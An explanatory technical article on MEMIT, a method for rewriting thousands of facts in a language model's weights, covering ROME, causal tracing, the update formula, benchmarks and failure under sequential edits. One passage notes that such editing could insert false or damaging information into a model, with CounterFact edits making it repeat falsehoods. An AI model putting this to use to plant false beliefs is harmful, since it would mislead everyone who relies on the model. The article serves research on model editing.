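# MEMIT: editing thousands of facts in a language model at once

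## What is MEMIT, and what problem was it built to solve?

MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) is a method for changing thousands of facts in a language model at once. It computes new weights for a few of the model's layers instead of retraining the model. Kevin Meng, Arnab Sen Sharma, Alex Andonian, Yonatan Belinkov and David Bau, of MIT, Northeastern University and the Technion, released it in October 2022. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma et al., 2023) reported that it could edit thousands of facts in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, open models with 6 and 20 billion parameters. ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, marked the paper as a top-25% submission and gave it an oral presentation in 2023. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, supported the project with an AI alignment grant.

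A language model learns facts from its training text and has no built-in way to update them afterwards. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues use GPT-3 to illustrate the problem on their project's web page, *Mass Editing Memory in a Transformer*. GPT-3 correctly placed the star Polaris in Ursa Minor, but it placed the more obscure Arneb in Aquila instead of Lepus. It also named Mike Pence as the current vice president of the United States, though he no longer held the office. Retraining a large model to correct such errors is expensive. Fine-tuning, or further training on a corrected sentence, is cheaper but tends to overfit when given a single example. The model may reproduce the sentence but still fail on a rewording of it, or its answers to unrelated questions may change too.

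### What a good edit has to do

MEMIT treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Michael Jordan, plays sport, basketball). A prompt gives the subject and relation, as in "Michael Jordan plays the sport", and the model predicts the object as the next word. An edit changes the object, for example from basketball to baseball. Because triples have a direction, "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" count as two facts, and changing both takes two edits.

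Efficacy measures whether the model now favours baseball when given the prompt used to make the edit. Generalization is the same test on paraphrases, such as a question about which sport Jordan plays professionally. Specificity is tested on neighbouring subjects that share the old object, so the model should still say that other basketball players play basketball. Fluency concerns the text the model writes after the edit. It is usually measured by the entropy of two- and three-word sequences, which drops when a damaged model starts repeating itself.

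The main test set, CounterFact, contains 21,919 records built around deliberately false statements. False statements make the test harder, because making an already likely answer more likely is little evidence that an editor works. An edit succeeds on CounterFact when the new object becomes more probable than the true one, even if some third word is more probable than either. The other common test set, zsRE, consists of question-answer pairs, but it requires the target to be the model's top answer.

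### Why a layer of weights can act as a memory

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector for each one, the hidden state, which it revises layer by layer. Every layer adds two vectors to it:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$. The attention term $a_i^{(l)}$ brings in information from earlier tokens. The term $m_i^{(l)}$ comes from the MLP layer, a small feed-forward network that processes each token position separately. The MLP multiplies its input by a first matrix, $W_{fc}$, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, $W_{proj}$, which is the one MEMIT edits.

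MLP layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that each row of a layer's first matrix is a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and that the matching row of the second matrix is a value, which the layer adds to its output in proportion to the key's response. They sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each key most, and had graduate students look for common patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every sampled key. One key responded to passages about television shows, and another to passages that broke off in the middle of a time range.

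The evidence about values was weaker. Even in the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the word that followed its key's best example at most about 3.5% of the time, though this is far above chance. A typical input also activates hundreds of keys at once, so it would be wrong to think of each fact as stored in a single neuron.

The version of the idea behind MEMIT is older and asks less of individual neurons. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, and Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, described memories that superimpose many pairs of vectors in one set of connections. To store a key $k_j$ with its value $v_j$, one adds the outer product $v_j k_j^\top$ to a matrix $M$. To recall the first value, one multiplies $M$ by the first key:

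$$M k_1 = v_1 (k_1^\top k_1) + \sum_{j \neq 1} v_j (k_j^\top k_1)$$

If the keys are at right angles to one another, the sum vanishes and $v_1$ comes back unchanged except for its scale. Otherwise, the sum mixes other stored values into the result. This interference is the basic reason writing many facts into one matrix is harder than writing one. In a transformer, the key is the whole vector that enters $W_{proj}$ and the value is the whole vector that comes out.

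### ROME, the one-fact predecessor

MEMIT extends ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which largely the same group published in February 2022. ROME began with the question of which hidden states matter when a model recalls a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) answered it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* with a procedure they named causal tracing.

They first ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", for which it predicts "Seattle", and recorded every hidden state. Next they ran the same prompt with random noise added to the vectors for the subject's tokens, enough that the model usually no longer predicted "Seattle". They then repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one clean hidden state, at one token and one layer, and letting the computation continue from there. The rise in the probability of "Seattle", compared with the first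 noisy run, measures how much that state contributes to recall.

The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Restoring one state, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. States right before the answer also mattered, as expected, since the model's output is computed from them. The new finding was the earlier site, at the last subject token, where MLP layers contributed the most. Their contribution there peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

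In a further test, the researchers froze the MLP layers at the subject's last token in their noisy state. Restoring hidden states in the lowest layers then no longer helped the model recover the correct answer. Freezing attention had no such effect. They concluded that middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and output stored properties of it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. Researchers later disputed whether tracing shows where a model stores a fact.

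ROME puts the hypothesis to work by writing a new fact into one such layer. The key $k_*$ is the vector that enters $W_{proj}$ at the subject's last token, averaged over a set of texts in which random words precede the subject. To find the value $v_*$, gradient descent searches for an output vector that makes the model predict the new object. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "[subject] is a" close to what they were, so that Jordan does not stop being a person in the process. The weights stay fixed throughout this search and change only in the last step:

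$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

$W$ is the old matrix, and $C$ describes how key vectors are usually distributed, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves exactly $v_*$, so the layer now returns the new value for this subject. Among the matrices that satisfy this condition, $\hat{W}$ fits the layer's existing key-value pairs with the least squared error. The change is a single outer product, which is a matrix of rank one, and this gives the method its name.

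On 7,500 CounterFact records in GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100% on efficacy, 96.4% on generalization and 75.4% on specificity, compared with 78.1% specificity for the unedited model. Plain fine-tuning matched ROME's efficacy, but its specificity fell to 40.4%. In one example, Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The edited model then credited Curie with inventing the first vaccine, but it did not move another physicist, Robert Millikan, into medicine, as two competing editors did. Volunteers who compared samples found ROME's text more consistent with the new fact than text from a constrained form of fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent. The automatic scores did not show this difference in fluency.

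### From one fact to many

Meng and colleagues described ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, and stated that it edits only one fact at a time. A practical update might involve hundreds or thousands of facts. ROME can be applied repeatedly, but each update guarantees only its own fact and can disturb earlier ones. In the group's later tests, repeated ROME edits worked well for up to about 10 facts, but performance was degrading by 32.

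Other editors had shown similar problems by late 2022. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, introduced KnowledgeEditor, or KE, a network trained to output a weight change for a language model. Its inputs are a question, the model's current answer, the desired answer and the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use. In their example, a model that gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia answered "Windhoek" after the edit, even when the question was reworded. KE was built to edit one fact at a time. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, found that it almost totally failed when they made several updates in a row, and that off-the-shelf optimizers did far better. They recovered the lost performance by training the editor on sequences of updates.

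Model size was a separate obstacle. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested KE on four models of 2.7 to 11 billion parameters, and KE's success rate never rose above 4%. The paper's own editor, MEND, reached 81% to 89%. Like KE, MEND trains small networks to turn a fine-tuning gradient into an edit. For one token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the outer product of two vectors, so MEND's networks can work on those vectors instead of the full matrix, which would have around a hundred million entries in a large model.

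To edit several facts at once, MEND computes each edit separately and adds them together. It doesn't correct for interference between the edits, and its results got worse as batches grew. On a small question-answering model, its success rate fell from 98% for one edit to 89% for 25, 78% for 75 and 67% for 125.

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) then introduced SERAC, which stores edits in a list outside the model instead of changing the model's weights. A classifier checks whether a new question falls within the scope of any stored edit. If it does, a small second model answers using that edit; otherwise, the original model answers. SERAC handled 75 edits with almost no loss, while MEND came close to complete failure at that number. That is much worse than the 78% in MEND's own paper, probably in part because MEND had trained on at most 10 edits at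 a time for this test, whereas in the earlier one its training and test batches were the same size.

Nobody had tried more than 75 edits with SERAC, and there was no sign that 75 was close to its limit, so it is easy to overstate MEMIT's advance over SERAC. The gain is clearer over methods that, like MEMIT, put the new facts into the model's own weights. The best earlier result among those methods was MEND's 125 edits, a third of which failed. The MEMIT paper tested 10,000.

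### What the authors wanted it for

MEMIT's purposes included keeping a model current and adding specialised knowledge to it. In November 2022, its developers used it to insert the results of that month's US elections into GPT-J. They also inserted the constellation that each of 289 stars belongs to, and the model's accuracy on these facts rose from 53% to 86%.

"Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" also raises the hope that methods based on interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs, might become a common alternative to fine-tuning. This broader aim helps explain the alignment grant. Fine-tuning adjusts weights without any account of what they do, whereas MEMIT derives its changes from an analysis of the model's internal computation. The paper predicts that better understanding of model internals will lead to more transparent ways to edit, control and audit models.

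"Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" also warned that a malicious actor could use MEMIT to insert false or damaging information into a model. Meng and colleagues had given a similar warning about ROME, and advised against treating language models as an authoritative source of facts in critical settings. CounterFact illustrates the risk, because each successful edit on it makes the model give a false answer even when the question is reworded, while most of its answers about similar subjects stay the same.

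## How does MEMIT write thousands of facts into a model's weights?

MEMIT starts from a list of edit requests. In the code that Meng and colleagues released, each request has a prompt with a gap in it ("{} plays the sport of"), a subject to fill the gap ("Michael Jordan") and the new object ("baseball"). For every request, the algorithm first uses gradient descent to find a hidden state that would make the model produce the new object. It then uses a formula to compute weight changes that bring about all these hidden states, working through the layers one by one.

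### Choosing the layers

ROME edits a single layer, while MEMIT edits a range of layers, which Meng and colleagues picked using the same causal tracing. They ran the tracing on 501 true statements that GPT-J completes correctly. They then ran it twice more, once with the attention layers at the subject's last token frozen in their noisy state and once with the MLP layers there frozen instead.

In GPT-J, as in GPT-2 XL, freezing attention hardly mattered, while freezing the MLP layers removed much of the benefit of restoring an early state. This loss shrank after layer 8, which suggests that by then the hidden state already holds most of what the MLP layers add. Meng and colleagues chose to edit layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J's 28, where the loss was largest. In GPT-NeoX they edited layers 6 to 10. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites later studies in which tracing scores predicted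 editing success poorly, though methods in this family typically still use tracing to choose layers.

MEMIT can spread an edit over several layers because the hidden state is a running sum. Whatever the MLP at layer 3 adds is still in the sum at layer 8, so the six MLPs from layer 3 to layer 8 can each add part of the change wanted at layer 8. From here on, $i$ indexes facts instead of tokens, every vector is taken at the last token of the fact's subject, and $L$ is the last critical layer, which is layer 8 in GPT-J.

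### A target vector for each fact

The desired change is a vector $\delta_i$. Gradient descent looks for the one that makes the new object most probable when it is added to the hidden state at layer $L$:

$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} -\log \mathbb{P}_{h_i^{(L)} + \delta}\left[\,o_i \mid x_j \oplus p(s_i, r_i)\,\right]$$

$p(s_i, r_i)$ is the prompt, such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and $o_i$ is the new object. The $x_j$ are $P$ random pieces of text that precede the prompt, so that the result does not depend on one particular context. The subscript means the model runs with $\delta$ added to the hidden state $h_i^{(L)}$ and is otherwise unchanged. The target is $z_i = h_i^{(L)} + \delta_i$.

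On GPT-J the search takes 25 steps, and Meng and colleagues cap the length of $\delta_i$ at three quarters of the length of the original hidden state. On GPT-NeoX they cap it at three tenths. The searches are independent, so a user with enough hardware could run thousands in parallel.

### The update for one layer

Each layer also needs a key for every fact. As in ROME, the key is computed at the subject's last token and averaged over random prefixes. If the prompt names the subject first, the relation, such as "plays the sport of", does not affect the key, because the model processes text from left to right.

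Now suppose that the layer already stores $n$ pairs of keys and values. Put the old keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K_0$ and the old values as the columns of $V_0$. Do the same with the new facts to get $K_1$ and $V_1$. Meng and colleagues assume that training has left the old weights $W_0$ at the best fit to the old pairs, meaning the smallest total squared error. For a least-squares fit this implies the standard condition

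$$W_0 K_0 K_0^\top = V_0 K_0^\top$$

MEMIT looks for new weights $W_0 + \Delta$ that fit the old and the new pairs together:

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \lVert (W_0+\Delta) K_0 - V_0 \rVert^2 + \lVert (W_0+\Delta) K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2$$

The same condition for the enlarged set of pairs is

$$(W_0 + \Delta)(K_0 K_0^\top + K_1 K_1^\top) = V_0 K_0^\top + V_1 K_1^\top$$

Subtracting the first condition from this one removes $V_0$ and leaves

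$$\Delta\,(K_0 K_0^\top + K_1 K_1^\top) = (V_1 - W_0 K_1)\,K_1^\top$$

Write $C_0$ for $K_0 K_0^\top$ and $R$ for $V_1 - W_0 K_1$, the gap between the values that the new facts need and the ones that the old weights return. Then

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

Without the inverse, the update would be $R K_1^\top$, the plain sum of outer products used in the associative memories of the 1970s, where stored items interfere with one another. In the inverse, the $K_1 K_1^\top$ term corrects for overlap among the new keys, and the $C_0$ term makes the change smaller in directions that old keys use heavily.

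Nobody knows which pairs a trained layer has stored, but the formula doesn't require them. The old values don't appear in it, and the old keys appear only through $C_0$, which records how strongly the entries of a key vary together and can be estimated from ordinary text. The assumption about training is also unnecessary, because the first condition holds automatically if $V_0$ is defined as whatever the layer now returns. This definition also shows that MEMIT protects the layer's current outputs, whether or not they are correct.

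For GPT-J, Meng and colleagues estimated $C_0$ from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. In *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) put this at about 44 million key vectors per layer and 36 hours on one GPU. They found that about 32,000 vectors gave nearly the same editing scores on GPT-J. Each GPT-J key has 16,384 entries, so the matrix in the formula has an inverse only if it is computed from at least that many linearly independent keys. Edits were much worse when they used only this minimum. They did not test whether a smaller sample does more harm to the model's other abilities.

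### What λ does

In practice $C_0$ is an average multiplied by a constant:

$$C_0 = \lambda \cdot \mathbb{E}[k k^\top]$$

$K_0 K_0^\top$ is a sum over all old keys, but the average of $kk^\top$ is taken over only the sampled keys, so $\lambda$ takes the place of the number of old keys. Meng and colleagues set it to 15,000 for GPT-J, which treats the layer as if it held 15,000 typical old keys, each with as much weight as one new fact. They used 20,000 for GPT-NeoX. A higher $\lambda$ protects existing behaviour more but weakens the edits. The GPT-J value has become a default in other work. *AnyEdit++* (2026), a method for editing longer passages, still sets $\lambda$ to 15,000 and uses 100,000 Wikipedia samples.

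### A worked example, with ROME for comparison

Take a layer whose keys have two entries and whose values are single numbers. It has five old keys, four copies of $(1,0)$ and one of $(0,1)$, and weights $W_0 = (1,0)$. The old outputs are therefore 1 for the common key and 0 for the rare one, and

$$C_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new fact has the key $(1,1)$ and needs the value 3.25. The old weights return 1 for it, so the residual is 2.25. MEMIT's formula gives

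$$\Delta = 2.25 \cdot (1,\ 1)\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = (0.25,\ 1)$$

ROME works from the same ingredients but requires the new output to be exactly 3.25.

| | MEMIT | ROME |
|---|---|---|
| Weight change $\Delta$ | (0.25, 1) | (0.45, 1.8) |
| Output for the new key (target 3.25) | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| Squared error on the new fact | 1.00 | 0 |
| Squared error on the four common keys | 0.25 | 0.81 |
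| Squared error on the rare key | 1.00 | 3.24 |
| Total squared error | 2.25 | 4.05 |

Both methods put four times as much of the change into the second weight as into the first, because four old keys use the first and only one uses the second. The methods' changes differ only in size. ROME divides the residual by $k^\top C_0^{-1} k$, which is 1.25 here, and MEMIT divides it by 1 plus that number. MEMIT stops short of the target, at the point where going further would add more error on the old keys than it would remove on the new one. Here $\lambda$ is 5, the number of old keys. Raising $\lambda$ to 50 would reduce the new output to 1.25, and lowering $\lambda$ to 0.5 would increase it to about 3.08.

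With thousands of facts, exact constraints become riskier. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) gives the usual reason for relaxing them, which is that so many would probably conflict or severely damage the model. They are not impossible, though. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, described ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective, preserving old outputs while memorizing new ones, and then derived a batch editor with exact constraints, EMMET:

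$$\Delta = R\,(K_1^\top C_0^{-1} K_1)^{-1} K_1^\top C_0^{-1}$$

For a single fact, EMMET's formula is the same as ROME's. For batches of up to 10,000 facts, EMMET performed almost exactly like MEMIT. Gupta and colleagues suggested that hitting the target exactly, as EMMET does, helps little because each key is an average over random prefixes and so only approximates the key that a real prompt produces.

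There is also a more mundane explanation. The inner matrix in EMMET's formula was numerically unstable, so they added 0.1 to each entry on its diagonal. Some algebra shows that the result is MEMIT's own formula with $C_0$ multiplied by 0.1:

$$R\,(K_1^\top C_0^{-1} K_1 + 0.1\,I)^{-1} K_1^\top C_0^{-1} = R K_1^\top (0.1\,C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

The version of EMMET they tested was therefore also a soft editor, with a smaller weight on the old keys. This fits their finding that EMMET needed a larger preservation weight than MEMIT to reach the same peak. If the constraints were exact, that weight would cancel out.

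Their comparison of MEMIT with ROME itself is better evidence. On 1,000 separate single edits to one layer of GPT-J, both methods scored 92.3 overall (the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization and specificity). On Llama-2-7B, ROME did better than MEMIT on paraphrases (96.7% against 91.7%) and slightly worse on specificity.

The choice between soft and hard constraints is a matter of degree. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts separate weights on the two halves of MEMIT's objective, storing new facts and preserving old ones. As the weight on the new facts goes to infinity, the solution becomes that of ROME and EMMET. If the weight on the old facts goes to infinity instead, the only changes allowed are those that keep the outputs for all old keys the same, which is the principle of a later editor, AlphaEdit.

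### Spreading the change over six layers

MEMIT applies the single-layer formula to each critical layer in ascending order. At layer $l$, Meng and colleagues run the model with the weights edited so far, collect the keys, and measure how far the hidden state at layer $L$ still is from its target. Each fact's residual at this layer is a share of the remaining distance:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{z_i - h_i^{(L)}}{L - l + 1}$$

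These vectors form the columns of $R$. The formula then gives the layer's update $\Delta$, which MEMIT adds to the weights before moving to the next layer. It has to run the model again for each layer because a change at layer 3, for example, alters the input to every later layer, so keys collected in advance would be out of date.

In GPT-J, layer 3 gets one sixth of the distance, layer 4 one fifth of what is left, and so on up to layer 8, which gets all of it. If every layer did exactly as asked, each would contribute one sixth of the total. But the soft constraint makes layers fall short, and the rule passes the shortfall on. Suppose that each layer stores half of what it is asked to, and that its contribution reaches layer 8 unchanged. The fraction left at the end is

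$$\tfrac{11}{12}\cdot\tfrac{9}{10}\cdot\tfrac{7}{8}\cdot\tfrac{5}{6}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.23$$

A single layer would have left 50%. However, the layers no longer contribute equally. Layer 3 supplies about 8% of the total and layer 8 about 23%.

Meng and colleagues spread the edits because earlier work had found that smaller parameter changes make a model more robust. The benefit depends on batch size. When Gupta and colleagues restricted MEMIT to one layer, it still worked on batches of 4,096 facts on GPT-J, 1,024 on GPT-2 XL and 256 on Llama-2-7B. Above those sizes, spreading the edits helped on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL but not on Llama-2-7B. *MetaKE* (2026) adopts the spreading rule as the standard allocation, and *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) applies it to a model that sends each token through only a few of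 its many MLP blocks.

### Do the early layers' shares do anything?

Gradient descent chooses $\delta_i$ for layer 8, and the earlier layers get scaled-down copies of the part that still has to be added. A vector that produces "baseball" when added at layer 8 may have a different effect when added at layer 3, because it then passes through five more layers.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, measured this on GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and Llama-3-8B. Without changing any weights, they added one layer's share to that layer's MLP output and recorded how much the probability of the new object rose. The last critical layer's share raised it by nearly 1.0, while the first layer's raised it by less than 0.1 in all three models. When they instead ran a separate gradient search for each layer, the resulting vector raised the probability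 by nearly 1.0 at every layer.

The low scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the first layer's share is only a fifth or a sixth of the full residual, MEMIT never uses it alone, and probability does not rise in proportion to the size of the change. In a second experiment, which gives stronger evidence, Li and colleagues edited the layers in order, running a new search at each one and stopping it once the new object was probable enough. On GPT-J the searches took an average of 10.5 steps at layer 3, 1.7 at layer 4, 0.1 at layer 5 and none after that, so almost no further change was needed after the first two layers.

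Their alternative, BLUE, edits only the first and last critical layers and computes a separate residual for each. They tested it on 2,000 CounterFact edits in successive batches of 100. On Llama-3-8B, BLUE raised MEMIT's efficacy from 65.7% to 99.6% and its specificity from 51.6% to 83.8%. On GPT-J, where MEMIT's efficacy was already 98.6%, the main gain was in specificity, which rose from 63.6% to 74.6%.

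BLUE had mixed results in the setting MEMIT was built for, a single large batch of edits. With 10,000 facts on GPT-J, it raised generalization from 87.1% to 97.4% but lowered specificity from 74.1% to 64.9%. Li and colleagues acknowledged that the stronger edits also affect unrelated knowledge. They kept MEMIT's other settings, so a higher $\lambda$ might recover some of the lost specificity. In a large batch, the weak shares MEMIT gives to early layers may partly protect unrelated knowledge. The case against spreading edits evenly across layers is much stronger when the edits arrive in many small batches.

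### When several facts share a subject

Taking the key from the subject is the other design choice with a clear drawback. Two requests about John Smith, one on his sport and one on his country, can have identical keys at every layer, even though the gradient search gives each its own target. MEMIT's check for conflicting requests doesn't catch this because it removes only requests that share both subject and relation. A matrix returns one output for each input, so the least-squares solution approximates the average of the targets. With two facts, each gets half of its own residual mixed with half of the other's, and with 100, each gets a hundredth of its own mixed with a hundredth of each of the others.

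Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, built two test sets to isolate the problem. They collected 100 relations that apply to people, such as doctoral advisor, with one object for each. The sets differ only in their subjects: in one, all 100 facts concern John Smith, and in the other, each concerns a different person. At a batch size of 100 on GPT-J, MEMIT's efficacy was 1.00 with distinct subjects and 0.27 with the shared one. With the shared subject, efficacy already fell sharply at two facts. Specificity for John Smith was 1.00, but only because so few edits had succeeded.

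Two further results support the collision as the cause. Fine-tuning, which has no fixed keys, did no worse on the shared subject (0.52) than on distinct subjects (0.47). Dong and colleagues varied the distance between keys in a batch, using a small Qwen model, and found that efficacy was lower when the keys were closer together. Putting the relation before the subject, as in "The name of the father of John Smith", moves the keys somewhat apart.

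Their repair runs one gradient search per subject instead of one per fact, looking for a single value that makes all of the subject's new objects probable:

$$v = \arg\min_{v} \sum_{j} -\log \mathbb{P}_v\left[\,o_j \mid s, r_j\,\right]$$

This can work because one vector can carry several properties at once, and attention later picks out the one that fits the relation. At batch sizes where MEMIT's efficacy had fallen to around 50%, MEMIT-Merge kept it above 90%, and the two methods did equally well when the subjects were distinct. With 100 facts about one person, merging only partly fixes the problem. Its efficacy was 0.51 on GPT-J and 0.71 on Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.38 for plain MEMIT on Llama-3-8B. One possible reason is that the length of $\delta_i$ is capped, so a single vector of limited size has to carry all 100 facts. Merging also requires all of a subject's new facts to be in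 the same batch, so it doesn't protect a fact about John Smith from last month's batch if this month's batch contains another.

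## How many facts can MEMIT hold before the model suffers?

The limit depends mostly on whether the facts are added all at once or gradually. MEMIT wrote 10,000 facts into GPT-J in one batch, and the model recalled nearly all of them, with a moderate loss of accuracy on neighbouring subjects. When later researchers applied edits one at a time or in small groups, models broke down after one or two thousand edits.

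### How the two test sets keep score

Meng and colleagues measured specificity on zsRE by asking the model one randomly chosen, unrelated question for each edit and counting only its top answer. Unedited GPT-J answers only 27.0% of those questions correctly, so an editing method that left those answers unchanged would also score about 27%.

CounterFact only compares the probabilities of the new, false object and the true one. Unedited GPT-J prefers the false object in 15.2% of cases, and on neighbouring subjects it prefers the true one in 83.5%. A model that has lost all its knowledge and ranks the two at random would get about 50% on efficacy, generalization and specificity. Its overall score, the harmonic mean of the three, would therefore also be about 50, higher than the unedited model's 22.4.

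zsRE has a different weakness. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, took facts they had successfully edited in zsRE's question format and tested them as sentences to complete. About 70% of the time, the new answer did not appear. After one ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave Harvard when asked which college Herb Pomeroy attended, but it completed "Herb Pomeroy attended the college of" with Oxford University. A high zsRE score may partly show that the model has learned to answer a question in a particular format.

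### Ten thousand facts in one batch

After MEMIT inserted 10,000 true zsRE facts into GPT-J, the model's accuracy on those facts (efficacy) rose from 26.4% to 96.7%, and its accuracy on paraphrases was 89.7%. Accuracy on unrelated questions (specificity) barely changed, from 27.0% to 26.6%. Fine-tuning reached 69.6% efficacy. ROME (21.0%) and MEND (19.4%) left the model less accurate on the inserted facts than before editing. ROME also cut specificity to 0.9%.

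Meng and colleagues then inserted 10,000 CounterFact edits:

| Model and editor | Score | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 22.4 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 85.8 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 67.6 | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 293.9 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 50.3 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 |
| GPT-J, MEND | 23.1 | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 618.4 |
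| GPT-NeoX, unedited | 23.7 | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 | 620.4 |
| GPT-NeoX, MEMIT | 82.0 | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 606.4 |

MEMIT's main cost was about ten points of specificity on each model.

Fine-tuning had the highest efficacy in the table, but Meng and colleagues describe its output as a complete generation failure. Efficacy depends only on the probabilities of two objects right after the prompt, so it doesn't measure the quality of what the model writes next. Fluency fell by more than half because the model repeated itself.

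ROME's three scores of about 50% are what random ranking would produce. Its fluency score is almost normal, but Meng and colleagues also measured how similar each generated text was to a Wikipedia article on the new object. That similarity fell from 29.4 to 3.3 with ROME and rose to 40.1 with MEMIT. ROME's output was probably varied nonsense, which can still get a normal fluency score because the score measures entropy.

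Meng and colleagues repeated the CounterFact test at 17 sizes, from one edit to 10,000. MEND worked for one edit, was declining rapidly by six and had lost all efficacy before 1,000. Its specificity is so high at 10,000 because it hardly changed the model. ROME generalized better than MEMIT at the smallest sizes, with slightly lower specificity, but was already degrading by 32 edits. The fine-tuning curve is less informative at small sizes because the researchers tuned its regularization only for 10,000 edits.

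The comparison with ROME also doesn't isolate the effect of the editing method, because MEMIT solved for all 10,000 facts jointly while ROME made 10,000 updates one after another. EMMET, the batch version of ROME, matched MEMIT at this size, so most of MEMIT's lead over ROME seems to come from solving for the facts together. The comparison left out SERAC because its code was not yet public.

### Running time, harder facts and design choices

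Making 10,000 edits to GPT-J took 7.44 hours with MEMIT, 12.29 hours with ROME, 29 minutes with fine-tuning and 98 seconds with MEND, not counting the time to train MEND's networks. MEMIT spent 6.54 hours searching for target vectors, which it did one at a time rather than in parallel, and 0.90 hours computing and inserting the weight changes.

Some facts are harder to edit than others. Meng and colleagues made 300 edits for each of 27 relations, and every method had trouble changing the sport an athlete plays. For that relation and for the company that owns a product, MEMIT also traded specificity against generalization. Variety within a batch made little difference. When the researchers mixed pairs of relations, such as people's citizenship and countries' official languages, in batches of up to 700 facts, the results were close to the average for the two relations alone.

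MEMIT looks worse in the star demonstration than on CounterFact. After a small batch of edits, GPT-J placed about 40 of the 289 stars in the wrong constellation, an accuracy of 86%. The election edits reached 100% efficacy and 94% generalization, but they were scored by CounterFact's easier rule.

Meng and colleagues also varied which layers they edited and the value of $\lambda$. Within the critical region, editing more MLP layers improved efficacy, generalization and specificity. Editing late MLP layers did considerably worse, as did editing attention layers, whether early or late. Raising $\lambda$ steadily reduced efficacy and generalization but improved specificity and fluency, and the overall score peaked when $\lambda$ was around 10,000.

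### When edits arrive one after another

A model in use would need new facts every week rather than in one large batch. Gupta and colleagues simulated this by applying up to 2,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J one at a time, each about a different subject. Along the way, they checked whether the newest edit worked, how many earlier edits the model had forgotten, and how well it did on four language tasks, including sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection.

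Forgetting happened in two phases. In the first, gradual forgetting, the model slowly lost earlier edits, and new edits increasingly affected neighbouring facts. In the second, catastrophic forgetting, the model abruptly lost most of its earlier edits. With MEMIT, the catastrophic phase began after about 1,400 edits. ROME's decline started anywhere from 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the sample, and ROME forgot about three times as many facts as MEMIT. GPT-J kept its performance on language tasks under MEMIT, but GPT-2 XL lost the ability to detect paraphrases long before its catastrophic phase.

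ROME and MEMIT failed for different reasons. With ROME, a single "disabling edit" could cripple a model even when it was the first edit made, and it moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit did. When Gupta and colleagues applied the facts that had triggered MEMIT's collapse to a fresh model, they did not cripple it, which showed that MEMIT's damage had built up over the sequence of edits.

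More recently, Singh (2026) found in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* that ROME lost all its earlier edits and all its locality by 25 sequential edits on GPT-2 XL, and the collapse recurred on GPT-J. MEMIT kept both its earlier edits and its locality at 100% on GPT-J "through the recorded checkpoints". This supports MEMIT's advantage over ROME, but it does not show that MEMIT can continue indefinitely. Singh does not give the number of MEMIT edits, and a run of a few hundred would end long before the point where Gupta and colleagues saw collapse.

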